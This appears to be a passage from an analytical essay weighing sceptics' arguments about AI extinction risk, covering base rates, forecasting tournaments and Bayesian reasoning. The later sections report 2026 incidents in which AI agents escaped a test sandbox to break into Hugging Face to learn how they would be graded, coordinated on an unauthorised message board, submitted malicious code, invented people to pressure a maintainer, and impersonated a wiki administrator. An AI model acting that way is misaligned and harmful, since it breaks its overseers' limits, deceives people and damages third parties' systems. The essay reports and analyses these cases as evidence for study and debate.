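Ng also said that evil AI was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. If nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like, researchers may spend years solving problems that those systems don't have. This argument could hold even if the risk is high in the long run.

Stuart Russell argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. His example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 illustrates the same point as the meteor in the write-up of Mitchell's debate. He also imagines humanity sending an out-of-office reply to an email from a superior alien civilization that says it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. He thinks a better comparison with Mars is a plan to move the human race there without considering what people will breathe.

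In Russell's examples, everyone knows what is coming. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive and how it will work. Uncertainty about the date is still a poor reason to wait. If preparation takes 15 years and the median date of 2050 is right, people who start in 2035 will have a 50% chance of finishing too late.

Uncertainty about the design of dangerous AI is a better reason to delay planning, and the record so far partly supports it. Marcus writes that none of the safety work funded by people who fear extinction has produced a demonstrated, working solution to the core problem. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, much of the current research on controlling them may be useless for whatever replaces them.

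Ng's argument was much stronger in 2015, when researchers had nothing like a modern agent to study. They can now watch agents cheat on tasks and test ways to stop them, and some of what they learn may apply to other designs. A good deal of preparation hardly depends on whether the first dangerous system will be a language model. Companies can protect their models from theft, and governments can set up incident reporting and negotiate with one another.

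## What do failed doomsday predictions and base rates show?

People have prepared for the end of the world many times, and it has never come. Sceptics about AI catastrophe draw two conclusions from this. The first is that we should distrust people who predict doom, because such predictions have always been wrong. The second is that a new technology is unlikely to wipe out humanity, because none has ever done so. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but only the second is about how dangerous technology is.

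### Prophets and programmers

In the chapter of *Enlightenment Now* on existential threats, Pinker argues from failed predictions of doom. He writes that seers have warned of imminent doom at least since the Hebrew prophets, and that Hollywood has made more than 250 films about the end of the world. He thinks audiences encourage such warnings by seeing people who spread fear as serious and calmer people as naive.

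His main modern example is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year. In the 1990s, computer scientists warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read the year as 1900 and crash. People feared for bank balances, aircraft and nuclear power plants. Organisations spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong when the date arrived.

The Y2K repairs may be why nothing went wrong. The US Senate's final report concluded that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 percent. Pinker compares the programmers who took credit to a man who sells elephant repellent and points to the lack of elephants. He notes that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems either. This is a good argument because the unprepared serve as a rough control group, but they may have depended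 less on old software or benefited from other people's repairs.

But showing that a witness is unreliable removes a reason to believe a claim without giving a reason to believe the opposite. If a man has shouted "fire" every day for a year, his shout today is no evidence of a fire, and your estimate should be the usual rate of fires in such buildings. It should be lower only if he is more likely to shout when there is no fire. Similarly, someone who ignores Hubinger's 10 percent completely still needs an estimate of their own.

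The record also mixes warnings made on very different grounds. Technical warnings have done better than religious ones, though not consistently. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and was badly wrong. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds forecasting research, has pointed out that many old forecasts are too imprecise to score, so a proper success rate would be hard to calculate.

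Pinker also suspects that experts overestimate the probability of rare disasters, because vivid and frightening possibilities come to mind easily. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested a related idea in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave probabilities that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists overestimated the danger less than other forecasters did, though the researchers had expected them to exaggerate it because alarm makes their field look important. When specialists thought a country more likely than not to acquire the weapons, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, against 45 percent for non-specialists. AI researchers may be different, but we can't assume that people exaggerate a danger because they study it.

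### Laplace's rule

The argument from technology's clean record needs a number. The usual way to get one is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Suppose an event has some fixed chance p of happening in each case, and at the start you consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. You then see n cases in which it doesn't happen. A given p had a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of producing that record, so you weight each p by this amount and take the average:

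P(event in the next case) = ∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/(n + 2)

If a hundred technologies have arrived without killing everyone, the chance that the next one does is 1/102, or about 1 percent. To reach the 0.01 percent in the lists, we would need 9,998 such technologies. A historian could probably name a hundred inventions as important as printing or the steam engine. To reach nearly 10,000, they would have to include minor ones like the zip fastener, whose safety shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of AI risk.

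A sceptic can fairly object that the rule's starting estimate is too high. With no observed cases it is 1/2, which would mean the first stone axe had an even chance of ending humanity. In effect, the rule gives this starting estimate as much weight as two observed cases. If we keep that weight but start from a guess g, the estimate after n harmless technologies is 2g/(n + 2). Starting at 1 percent, a hundred harmless technologies lower the estimate to about 0.02 percent, which is close to the figure in the lists.

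But the clean record divides the estimate by 51 whether we start at 50 percent or 1 percent. The rest of the difference comes from the starting guess, which the sceptic has to defend on other grounds.

### Which cases are comparable?

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If the event has happened s times in n cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next case. The table uses this rule for every class except mammals, where the figure comes from how long a typical species lasts.

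| Reference class | Record | Resulting estimate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Major new technologies | None of 100 ended humanity | 1% per technology |
| Technologies that might kill most people (nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens) | Neither of 2 has ended humanity | 25% per technology |
| Centuries of human existence | None of about 2,000 ended in extinction | 0.05% per century |
| Mammal species | A typical species lasts about a million years | 0.01% per century |
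| Other human species that met ours (Neanderthals, Denisovans) | Both of 2 died out | 75% per meeting |

The mammal row matches LeCun's number in the lists, but it covers every cause of extinction and comes almost entirely from species that had no technology. Pinker uses the same species lifespan to argue that technology makes people safer, because it could one day protect them from asteroids and supervolcanoes. He may be right about natural disasters, but if their total risk is 0.01 percent per century, removing it would lower the risk of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points. A technology that added more risk than that would leave humanity worse off.

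The last row is weak evidence too. Researchers disagree about how much modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, and two cases are a very small sample. Chimpanzees have survived alongside a more capable species, and rats have thrived.

Human societies that met much stronger powers provide more cases. The Aztec and Inca states fell soon after the Spanish arrived, while Japan and Siam kept their independence. Many societies that lost control of their affairs later regained it, as India did in 1947, and most of the peoples involved still exist. These cases suggest a high chance of losing control, a lower chance of losing it permanently and a much lower chance of extinction.

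Choosing among these classes requires deciding what AI is like, which is the question already in dispute. People who think AI will remain a tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, will compare it with electricity, while those who expect autonomous systems smarter than people will compare it with the arrival of a new species. The estimates run from 0.01 percent to 75 percent, so the choice of class matters far more than careful counting within one.

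Someone unsure which reference class to use should average over the classes, just as they should allow for a flaw in any other argument. If the species comparison implies 75 percent, giving it a weight of only 2 percent adds 1.5 percentage points to the total, which is enough to rule out a near-zero estimate.

### Nobody left to keep the record

Every generation that counts past human extinctions will find none. It will also find no correct predictions of the end of the world, because nobody would have survived to record one. Treating these zeros as evidence of low risk is survivorship bias, the mistake that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the safety case for the Brookhaven collider.

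Suppose there are 1,000 planets where new technologies never cause extinction, and 1,000 where each new technology has a 1 percent chance of causing it. After a hundred technologies, all the safe planets still have inhabitants, and so do about 366 of the dangerous ones. People on all 1,366 planets have the same record of survival. If you knew only that you lived on one of them, you should put the chance that yours was dangerous at 27 percent, down from 50 percent before taking survival into account.

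The perfect record is therefore only weak evidence of safety. If the dangerous planets had a 0.1 percent risk per technology, about 905 of them would survive, and the estimate would fall only from 50 percent to 47.5 percent. A near-zero estimate depends on distinguishing a small risk from none, and a clean record of this length hardly helps with that.

Some philosophers would leave the estimate at 50 percent. They hold that people should take their own existence for granted, since they could not have observed anything else. This dispute matters only for disasters that leave no witnesses. If an AI had taken permanent control and left people alive, they would know about it.

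### Counting smaller disasters

Sceptics can avoid most of this problem by counting disasters that leave survivors. If technology were close to being able to kill everyone, we might expect it to have killed a tenth of humanity at some point, and it never has. The Second World War killed about 3 percent. The Black Death, which may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population in about five years, was caused by a bacterium rather than by technology.

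To estimate the chance of extinction from the record of smaller disasters, we have to assume how quickly disasters become rarer as they get deadlier. Suppose technological accidents that kill at least 8,000 people happen once a decade. Extinction would kill a million times as many. If accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, an accident that kills everyone happens once in 10 million years, or 0.001 percent per century. If frequency falls only with the square root of the death toll, it happens once in 10,000 years, or about 1 percent per century. We can't tell from the available data which assumption is right for the very largest disasters. Pinker himself says that such data scatter too much at the extreme end to give a reliable estimate.

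We can also count near-misses. In October 1962 the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In September 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming missiles was false. If there have been five such incidents and each had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the world had a 59 percent chance of getting through them all. These incidents make the absence of nuclear war since 1945 weaker evidence of safety, although optimists can say that somebody stopped the disaster each time. A nuclear war would also probably not have killed everyone.

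AI has too short a history for this kind of counting, but forecasters expect that to change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70 percent among superforecasters and 62 percent among experts.

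### The superforecasters' 0.38 percent

The most careful low estimate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. The AI experts' 3 percent in PauseAI's list also comes from this tournament.

Ezra Karger, who co-organised the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team read the forecasts of other teams. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain their reasoning. Their explanations came to more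 than 5 million words.

Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about 2100. For the distant questions, the organisers instead rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, and they gave prizes for persuasive explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
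| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2030 close to zero, which supports what Huang and Marcus said about that date. The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 is still near zero, but it is at least 38 times the figure in the lists for LeCun. They also considered AI the largest single threat of extinction, about five times as likely to cause it as nuclear war. LeCun's comparison with a nuclear holocaust fits their forecasts better for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, since they gave nuclear weapons 4 percent and AI about half that.

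Many of their reasons concern how hard it is to kill the last few people. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people worldwide belong to tribes with no outside contact. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. A third thought extinction was very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Others expected regulators to step in, or doubted that people would let AI run critical systems.

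As with Marcus's argument, the difficulty of killing everyone is a weaker reason to doubt a permanent loss of human control. The tournament didn't ask about that outcome, so the superforecasters' 0.38 percent covers only part of AI catastrophe, and their estimate for all of it could be above 1 percent.

Their estimate also depended on whether advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median 0.225 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The median rose to 1 percent when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, they put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3 percent.

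Both groups put the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004 percent by 2100. People can calculate a base rate for these risks from millions of years of evidence. The groups disagreed widely about AI, which has no such record, and this suggests that superforecasters don't simply give lower numbers to everything.

Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument in the study reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought as the chance of an embarrassing result moved further into the future. They found some support for this among the most worried participants, whose forecasts were extreme for the long run but not for the short run.

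The samples of experts and superforecasters may both be skewed. Comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cite the report's finding that 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter adds that about half of the experts dropped out. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters usually are. The known sceptics whom the institute later recruited for a study of the disagreement put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12 percent.

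### How the forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
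| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This result is a problem for anyone who relies on the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, since one of their reasons was that powerful AI might take a long time. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores don't show that the worried participants were right.

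Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. This gives some support to the sceptics' habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. On the AI questions, however, the same habit would have made their forecasts badly wrong.

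Superforecasters have since changed their minds about how fast AI will progress. In 2022 their median date for advanced AI was 2060, compared with the experts' 2046. In spring 2026 their date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts', though it was based on a different definition of advanced AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, over the preceding nine months they had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts had.

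They now give an 80 percent chance that such AI arrives before 2100. If their dates are spread out like the experts', three-quarters of that probability falls by 2065, so the chance of arrival by then is 60 percent. Multiplying this by the 1 percent from the follow-up survey gives a rough extinction estimate of 0.6 percent, nearly three times the 0.225 percent that the same survey group gave in 2022. This is still near zero, and it assumes that they haven't changed their minds about how dangerous such AI would be.

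In the institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI causing the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. These newer figures are for a broader outcome than extinction.

### A century ahead

Superforecasters were identified by their accuracy on questions about the next year or two, such as who would win a foreign election. The closest thing to a test of longer-range skill is the set of 25-year forecasts scored by Tetlock and colleagues. Forecasters did better than simple base rates, so the distant future isn't completely unpredictable. But they were less accurate the further ahead they looked, and specialists had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders.

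Even that test left out extremely rare events, the kind at issue here. The researchers chose subjects where change was uncommon, with a base rate of at least 5 percent over 25 years. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 3 percent risk from one of 0.38 percent, let alone from 0.01 percent.

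Telling a 3 percent estimate from a 0.38 percent one would take many comparable questions. If 100 independent events each had a 3 percent chance, the chance that none happened would be less than 5 percent, so seeing none would be strong evidence against the 3 percent estimate. If each had a 0.38 percent chance, the chance that none happened would be 68 percent. Equally strong evidence against 0.38 percent would require about 800 events, none of which happened. Researchers could test forecasters on that many rare events of other kinds to learn who estimates small probabilities well, but they would still have to assume that the skill carries over to AI.

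## Should an unprecedented catastrophe get any weight before there is evidence?

Forecasters have no track record on events like AI catastrophe, and some sceptics say extinction is speculation that deserves no weight until somebody produces data. Hong reported Huang's complaint that the industry's warnings have no grounding in "science". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that no step in Geoffrey Hinton's argument for it is credible. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes a 2023 passage in which Pinker wrote that people who fear AI start from a few assumptions and build "a chain of abstract reasoning" that ends far beyond anything we have experienced.

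A sceptic who demands evidence may want to see an actual catastrophe, a detailed account of how one would happen, or early signs we would expect if the danger were real.

### Waiting for a catastrophe

Nobody can prove in advance that extinction or a permanent loss of control will happen, and afterwards it would be too late to act. Giving such dangers no weight until they happen therefore means ignoring real ones as well as imaginary ones while there is still time to act.

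Physicists considered a danger of this kind in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had set off such a bomb, so there were no data. Hans Bethe and others calculated how quickly the burning air would gain and lose energy, and concluded that the reaction would die out. The example partly favours the sceptics, because the fear was groundless. But the physicists dismissed it because of what they knew about nuclear reactions, and relied little on the fact that the atmosphere had never caught fire before.

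Jordan would probably agree with this approach. He criticises AI companies by contrasting them with chemical engineers, who would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. Chemical engineers can avoid doing that only because they take explosions seriously before they happen.

Calling an idea science fiction is only weak evidence against it. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The first atomic bomb exploded 12 years later. But Wells also wrote about time travel and an invasion from Mars, and most of what novelists imagine never happens.

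### Asking for a detailed route

People who fear AI have tried to explain how it could cause a catastrophe. *AI 2027* even ends with drones hunting down the last survivors in bunkers and submarines, a passage Pinker quotes under the skeptical heading "Really? Really?"

It is reasonable to doubt any one detailed story of how AI could destroy humanity, since every added detail makes a story less likely. But if there are a thousand different ways for it to happen, and each has a one in 100,000 chance, the total risk is about 1 percent. Someone could read all thousand stories, correctly find each one far-fetched, and still be wrong to put the risk near zero. It is therefore hard to give a convincing answer when asked for a mechanism, because a vague answer sounds like speculation and adding detail makes it sound absurd.

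People who worry about AI catastrophe often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. This is a good reply to someone who wants to know exactly what an AI would do, but it is less convincing as an argument about the world, because chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI would have to get hold of factories, power stations and weapons, or persuade people to use theirs. Pinker also complains that the reasoning leaves out the countless "messy and unanticipatable nuisances" of the real world. A sceptic can fairly ask how an AI would get past the main obstacles, and an answer that appeals only to its intelligence is incomplete.

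Pinker's point about ignorance doesn't justify a near-zero estimate. He writes that the argument "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain". Suppose the chain has five links and we know so little that we give each one an even chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. To get down to 0.01 percent, we would have to give each link only about a 16 percent chance, and we would need to know something about the links to justify that.

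### What silence is worth

Early signs are the most useful evidence to ask for, because people can look for them in time to act. Finding none is more reassuring the more likely such signs would be if the danger were real.

Let D be the claim that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and suppose someone gives it a probability of 1 percent. Suppose also that if D is true there is a 90 percent chance of no sign yet, and that if D is false there is certain to be none. Silence is therefore slightly less likely if D is true (a likelihood ratio of 0.9), and by Bayes' rule,

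P(D | no sign) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.9%

The lack of evidence so far has lowered the estimate by a tenth. The reduction would be much larger if a real danger were likely to have produced evidence by now.

| Chance of a sign by now, if the danger is real | Estimate after seeing no sign, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.01% |

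In 2015, when most AI systems sorted pictures or recommended films, the world would have looked the same whether or not AI was going to become dangerous, so the absence of rebellious machines was almost no evidence of safety. Now that companies run large numbers of agents on real computers, several years without any serious misbehaviour would be good evidence of safety.

That evidence would be weaker if the public didn't hear about the misbehaviour. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access on 18 June to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI told the Australian government 12 weeks later, by emailing Medicare's public inbox. Anyone who said in August that no AI agent had broken into a government system would have been wrong, with no way of knowing it. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were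 examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios story quoted in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026).

People who are waiting for evidence before they worry should already account for the chance that it will appear. Carlsmith noticed that many people become more worried each time a better model comes out, and argued that they should already be more worried if they can see this coming, though he makes an exception for people whom the progress really did surprise. A consistent estimate equals the average of the estimates a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If someone says 0.01 percent today but sees a 10 percent chance that events in the next five years will raise their answer to 5 percent, today's answer should be at least 0.5 percent. A sceptic who says "show me an AI attacking real companies and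 I'll worry" should therefore already have considered how likely such an attack was.

### A danger that fits every observation

Sceptics reasonably object that some people interpret the signs so that every observation seems to fit the theory that AI is dangerous. If an AI misbehaves, it is dangerous, and if it behaves well, it may be biding its time. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" before it turns on humanity. But observations can't support a hypothesis that predicts all of them equally well.

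Korman makes a similar complaint about definitions. If people define superintelligence as AI that can get past any security control, then no control could stop it, but only because of the definition. He is right that this teaches us nothing about real machines. But the fear doesn't depend on that definition. An AI could be better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and security controls might or might not be able to stop it.

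An AI system either behaves well or misbehaves, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and can't both be higher if the danger is real. Someone who thinks good behaviour is evidence of danger must therefore think bad behaviour is evidence of safety. A worried person can consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence of safety, because a deceptive system would imitate it, and bad behaviour as strong evidence of danger. But then years of good behaviour don't support their view, and they need other arguments for their estimate. Evidence that supports neither side also leaves a sceptic's 1 percent estimate at 1 percent.

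### The agents of July 2026

By this summer, some signs had appeared. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to find out how the test would be graded, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, although people had first believed that only one or two were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

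In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The model submitted malicious code and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no harm. Moody (2026), writing on Techdirt, describes this case and another in which OpenAI agents took over an old German wiki to collaborate on their tasks and posed as its administrator. He objects to calling these agents "rogue" because the word personifies software and hides the important issues.

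LeCun blamed the people who ran the tests. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he said the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan also called it bad engineering and said OpenAI had let its agents do anything. Korman thinks the real danger is poor security, a mundane problem that people who fear extinction make worse by treating alignment as the only hope and neglecting ordinary controls.

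Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, told Lehmann that it is "complete and absolute nonsense" to expect AI systems to come alive, resent being exploited and wipe out humanity (*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, 2026). He takes the risks from agents more seriously than those from chatbots, and wants people to focus on more immediate problems such as cybersecurity and product liability. But few researchers who fear AI expect it to resent anything, so his remark doesn't address their main argument.

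On the other side, many safety researchers saw a failure of alignment. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) took the incidents as a reason for fear and aggressive regulation. Marcus, who had just told the public not to expect extinction by 2030, compared the agents to cars with defective brakes. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026), he called on companies to withdraw the agents until they could be fixed.

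### Leaky sandboxes and what leaked

Poor security and poor alignment can both be to blame. Better sandboxes would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, but a weak sandbox explains only how the agents got out, not why they then interfered with Hugging Face. Agents that respected other people's property would have left it alone even if they could reach it.

LeCun's remark that the agents did what they were asked is only loosely true. They were told to pass a hacking test, but nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. If he means that they were pursuing the goal they were given, his description also fits Russell's coffee robot, which needed no malice or drive for power to do harm.

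These incidents don't come close to showing that AI will take over. The OpenAI agents were trying to improve a test result, and there is no sign that they were seeking lasting power. Suppose break-ins like these had a 60 percent chance of happening by now if advanced AI will prove uncontrollable, and a 30 percent chance if it won't, since careless companies could cause them either way. Seeing them should then double the odds of the danger. Someone who started at 1 percent should move to about 2 percent, and someone at 0.01 percent to about 0.02 percent. That gives a confirmed sceptic little reason to panic, but the incidents do weaken the claim that there is no evidence at all.

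### What would change their minds?

People can easily fit an incident to their existing view after it happens, so their earlier predictions are more informative. LeCun said in 2023 that AI systems would take over only if somebody designed them to. The events of July don't refute that, because no agent tried to take over. But if he blames every future incident on a bad sandbox, his view will fit any observation, just as the view that well-behaved AI systems are waiting for a chance to take over does.

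Kapoor and Narayanan have checked their own predictions most openly. They expected dangerous behaviour to come to light while AI was still too weak to do serious harm, and they count the July incidents as support because the agents were bad at covering their tracks and the public reacted fiercely. They also admit that they paid too little attention to the risks of testing, underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. That last admission matters for any near-zero estimate that depends on companies being careful. They still regard the incidents mainly as a security problem and say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they don't think controlling more capable agents is a solved problem.

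Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that people can unplug today's AI, and that it would be time to be "a little worried" about an AI that could get its own electricity, spare parts and guarded warehouse. This is a clear test, which is more than most sceptics offer, but it comes very late, because people may no longer be able to switch off an AI that has its own power supply and armed guards.

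Some predictions from people worried about AI catastrophe are also hard to test. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three but has given no dates. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that will count against Coxon's warning about the end of the decade but hardly at all against Alexander's estimate.

When Alexander challenged him to a debate, Pinker suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead of an audience's vote. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the two would have to bet on something earlier, such as whether agents with ordinary tasks and no instruction to protect themselves will copy themselves to outside computers or gather resources they don't need. If LeCun is right about where drives come from, this should almost never happen, even in poorly built sandboxes.

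## Is refusing to give a number different from giving a tiny one?

Some people refuse to put any probability on AI catastrophe because they think nobody knows enough to give a meaningful one. This differs from giving a near-zero estimate, though the same person sometimes does both in one interview.

Asking what is wrong with Hubinger's 10 percent is a simple way to tell the two positions apart. Someone who thinks the probability is tiny will say 10 percent is too high, while someone who thinks no meaningful probability exists can only say it is unfounded, because calling it too high requires some idea of the right figure.

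### The case for refusing

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most thorough case for refusing to give a number. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask for evidence, and that a percentage for AI extinction has no more authority on its own than the alien estimate. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a percentage.

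Inductive estimates rely on past cases. Car insurers can use the accident records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change their estimate by 20 percent. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

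Deducing a probability requires a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and by using data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

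That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation much like what anyone might offer.

They argue that a track record can't show who is reliable about very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one who always reports it and one who never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, this floor changes the forecast on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, a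 floor of ε lowers the score by about ε² per question on average. Luck makes the average score over N questions vary by about √(0.1/N). The difference between the forecasters therefore becomes detectable only when N reaches about 1/ε⁴, or 100 million questions for a floor of 1 percent.

They go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. A few hundred questions about events much rarer than 1 in 100 would expose a forecaster who always said 1 percent. But they are right that nobody has a track record on anything like AI catastrophe.

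Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on probability estimates for unique events. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification and shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object in principle to giving such estimates, or to companies using them privately.

People on both sides agree that the numbers are weak. Hinton has estimated a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, but said that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Robbins quotes Pinker's reply to Alexander's 25 to 30 percent: "moods with decimal points". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains that Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific and gives a wild claim an air of authority, though Shendruk misstates Hubinger's deadline as 2030.

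### A range instead of a number

Someone who can't name a single probability may still be able to name a range. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, meaning a set of values that the person can't narrow down. Suppose someone's range for AI catastrophe this century runs from 0.001 to 20 percent. As far as they can tell, the risk might be one in 100,000 or one in five, so they have not said that it is negligible.

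The range has more than one middle, so taking the middle doesn't settle the matter. The ordinary average of the two ends is 10 percent. But the top is 20,000 times the bottom, so it seems just as natural to use the geometric mean, which is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top. That gives √(0.00001 × 0.2), or about 0.14 percent. Someone could therefore start from the same ignorance and arrive at either Hubinger's number or a near-zero estimate.

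Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the usual scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting the mean of their range, which high values pull upwards, although the median may be closer to what they believe. Some of the gap between worried and unworried people may come from how they summarise similar doubts. Axios reports that inside AI companies a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but most people would not understand a 10 percent risk from a plane or a drug that way.

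Even a very wide range can rule out a near-zero estimate. Hinton said that the chance of AI taking control is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and then offered 10 to 20 percent as a "wild guess", Fortune reported. He was almost as uncertain as anyone can be, but he still thought that LeCun was probably wrong. (He also said that nearly all experts could agree on this range, which is hard to square with the quarter of researchers who typed 0.)

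### From "nobody knows" to "it won't happen"

Uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is no more a reason to expect a good outcome than a bad one. People can easily slip from "nobody can say how likely this is" to "so it won't happen", a mistake Alexander calls the "safe uncertainty fallacy" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

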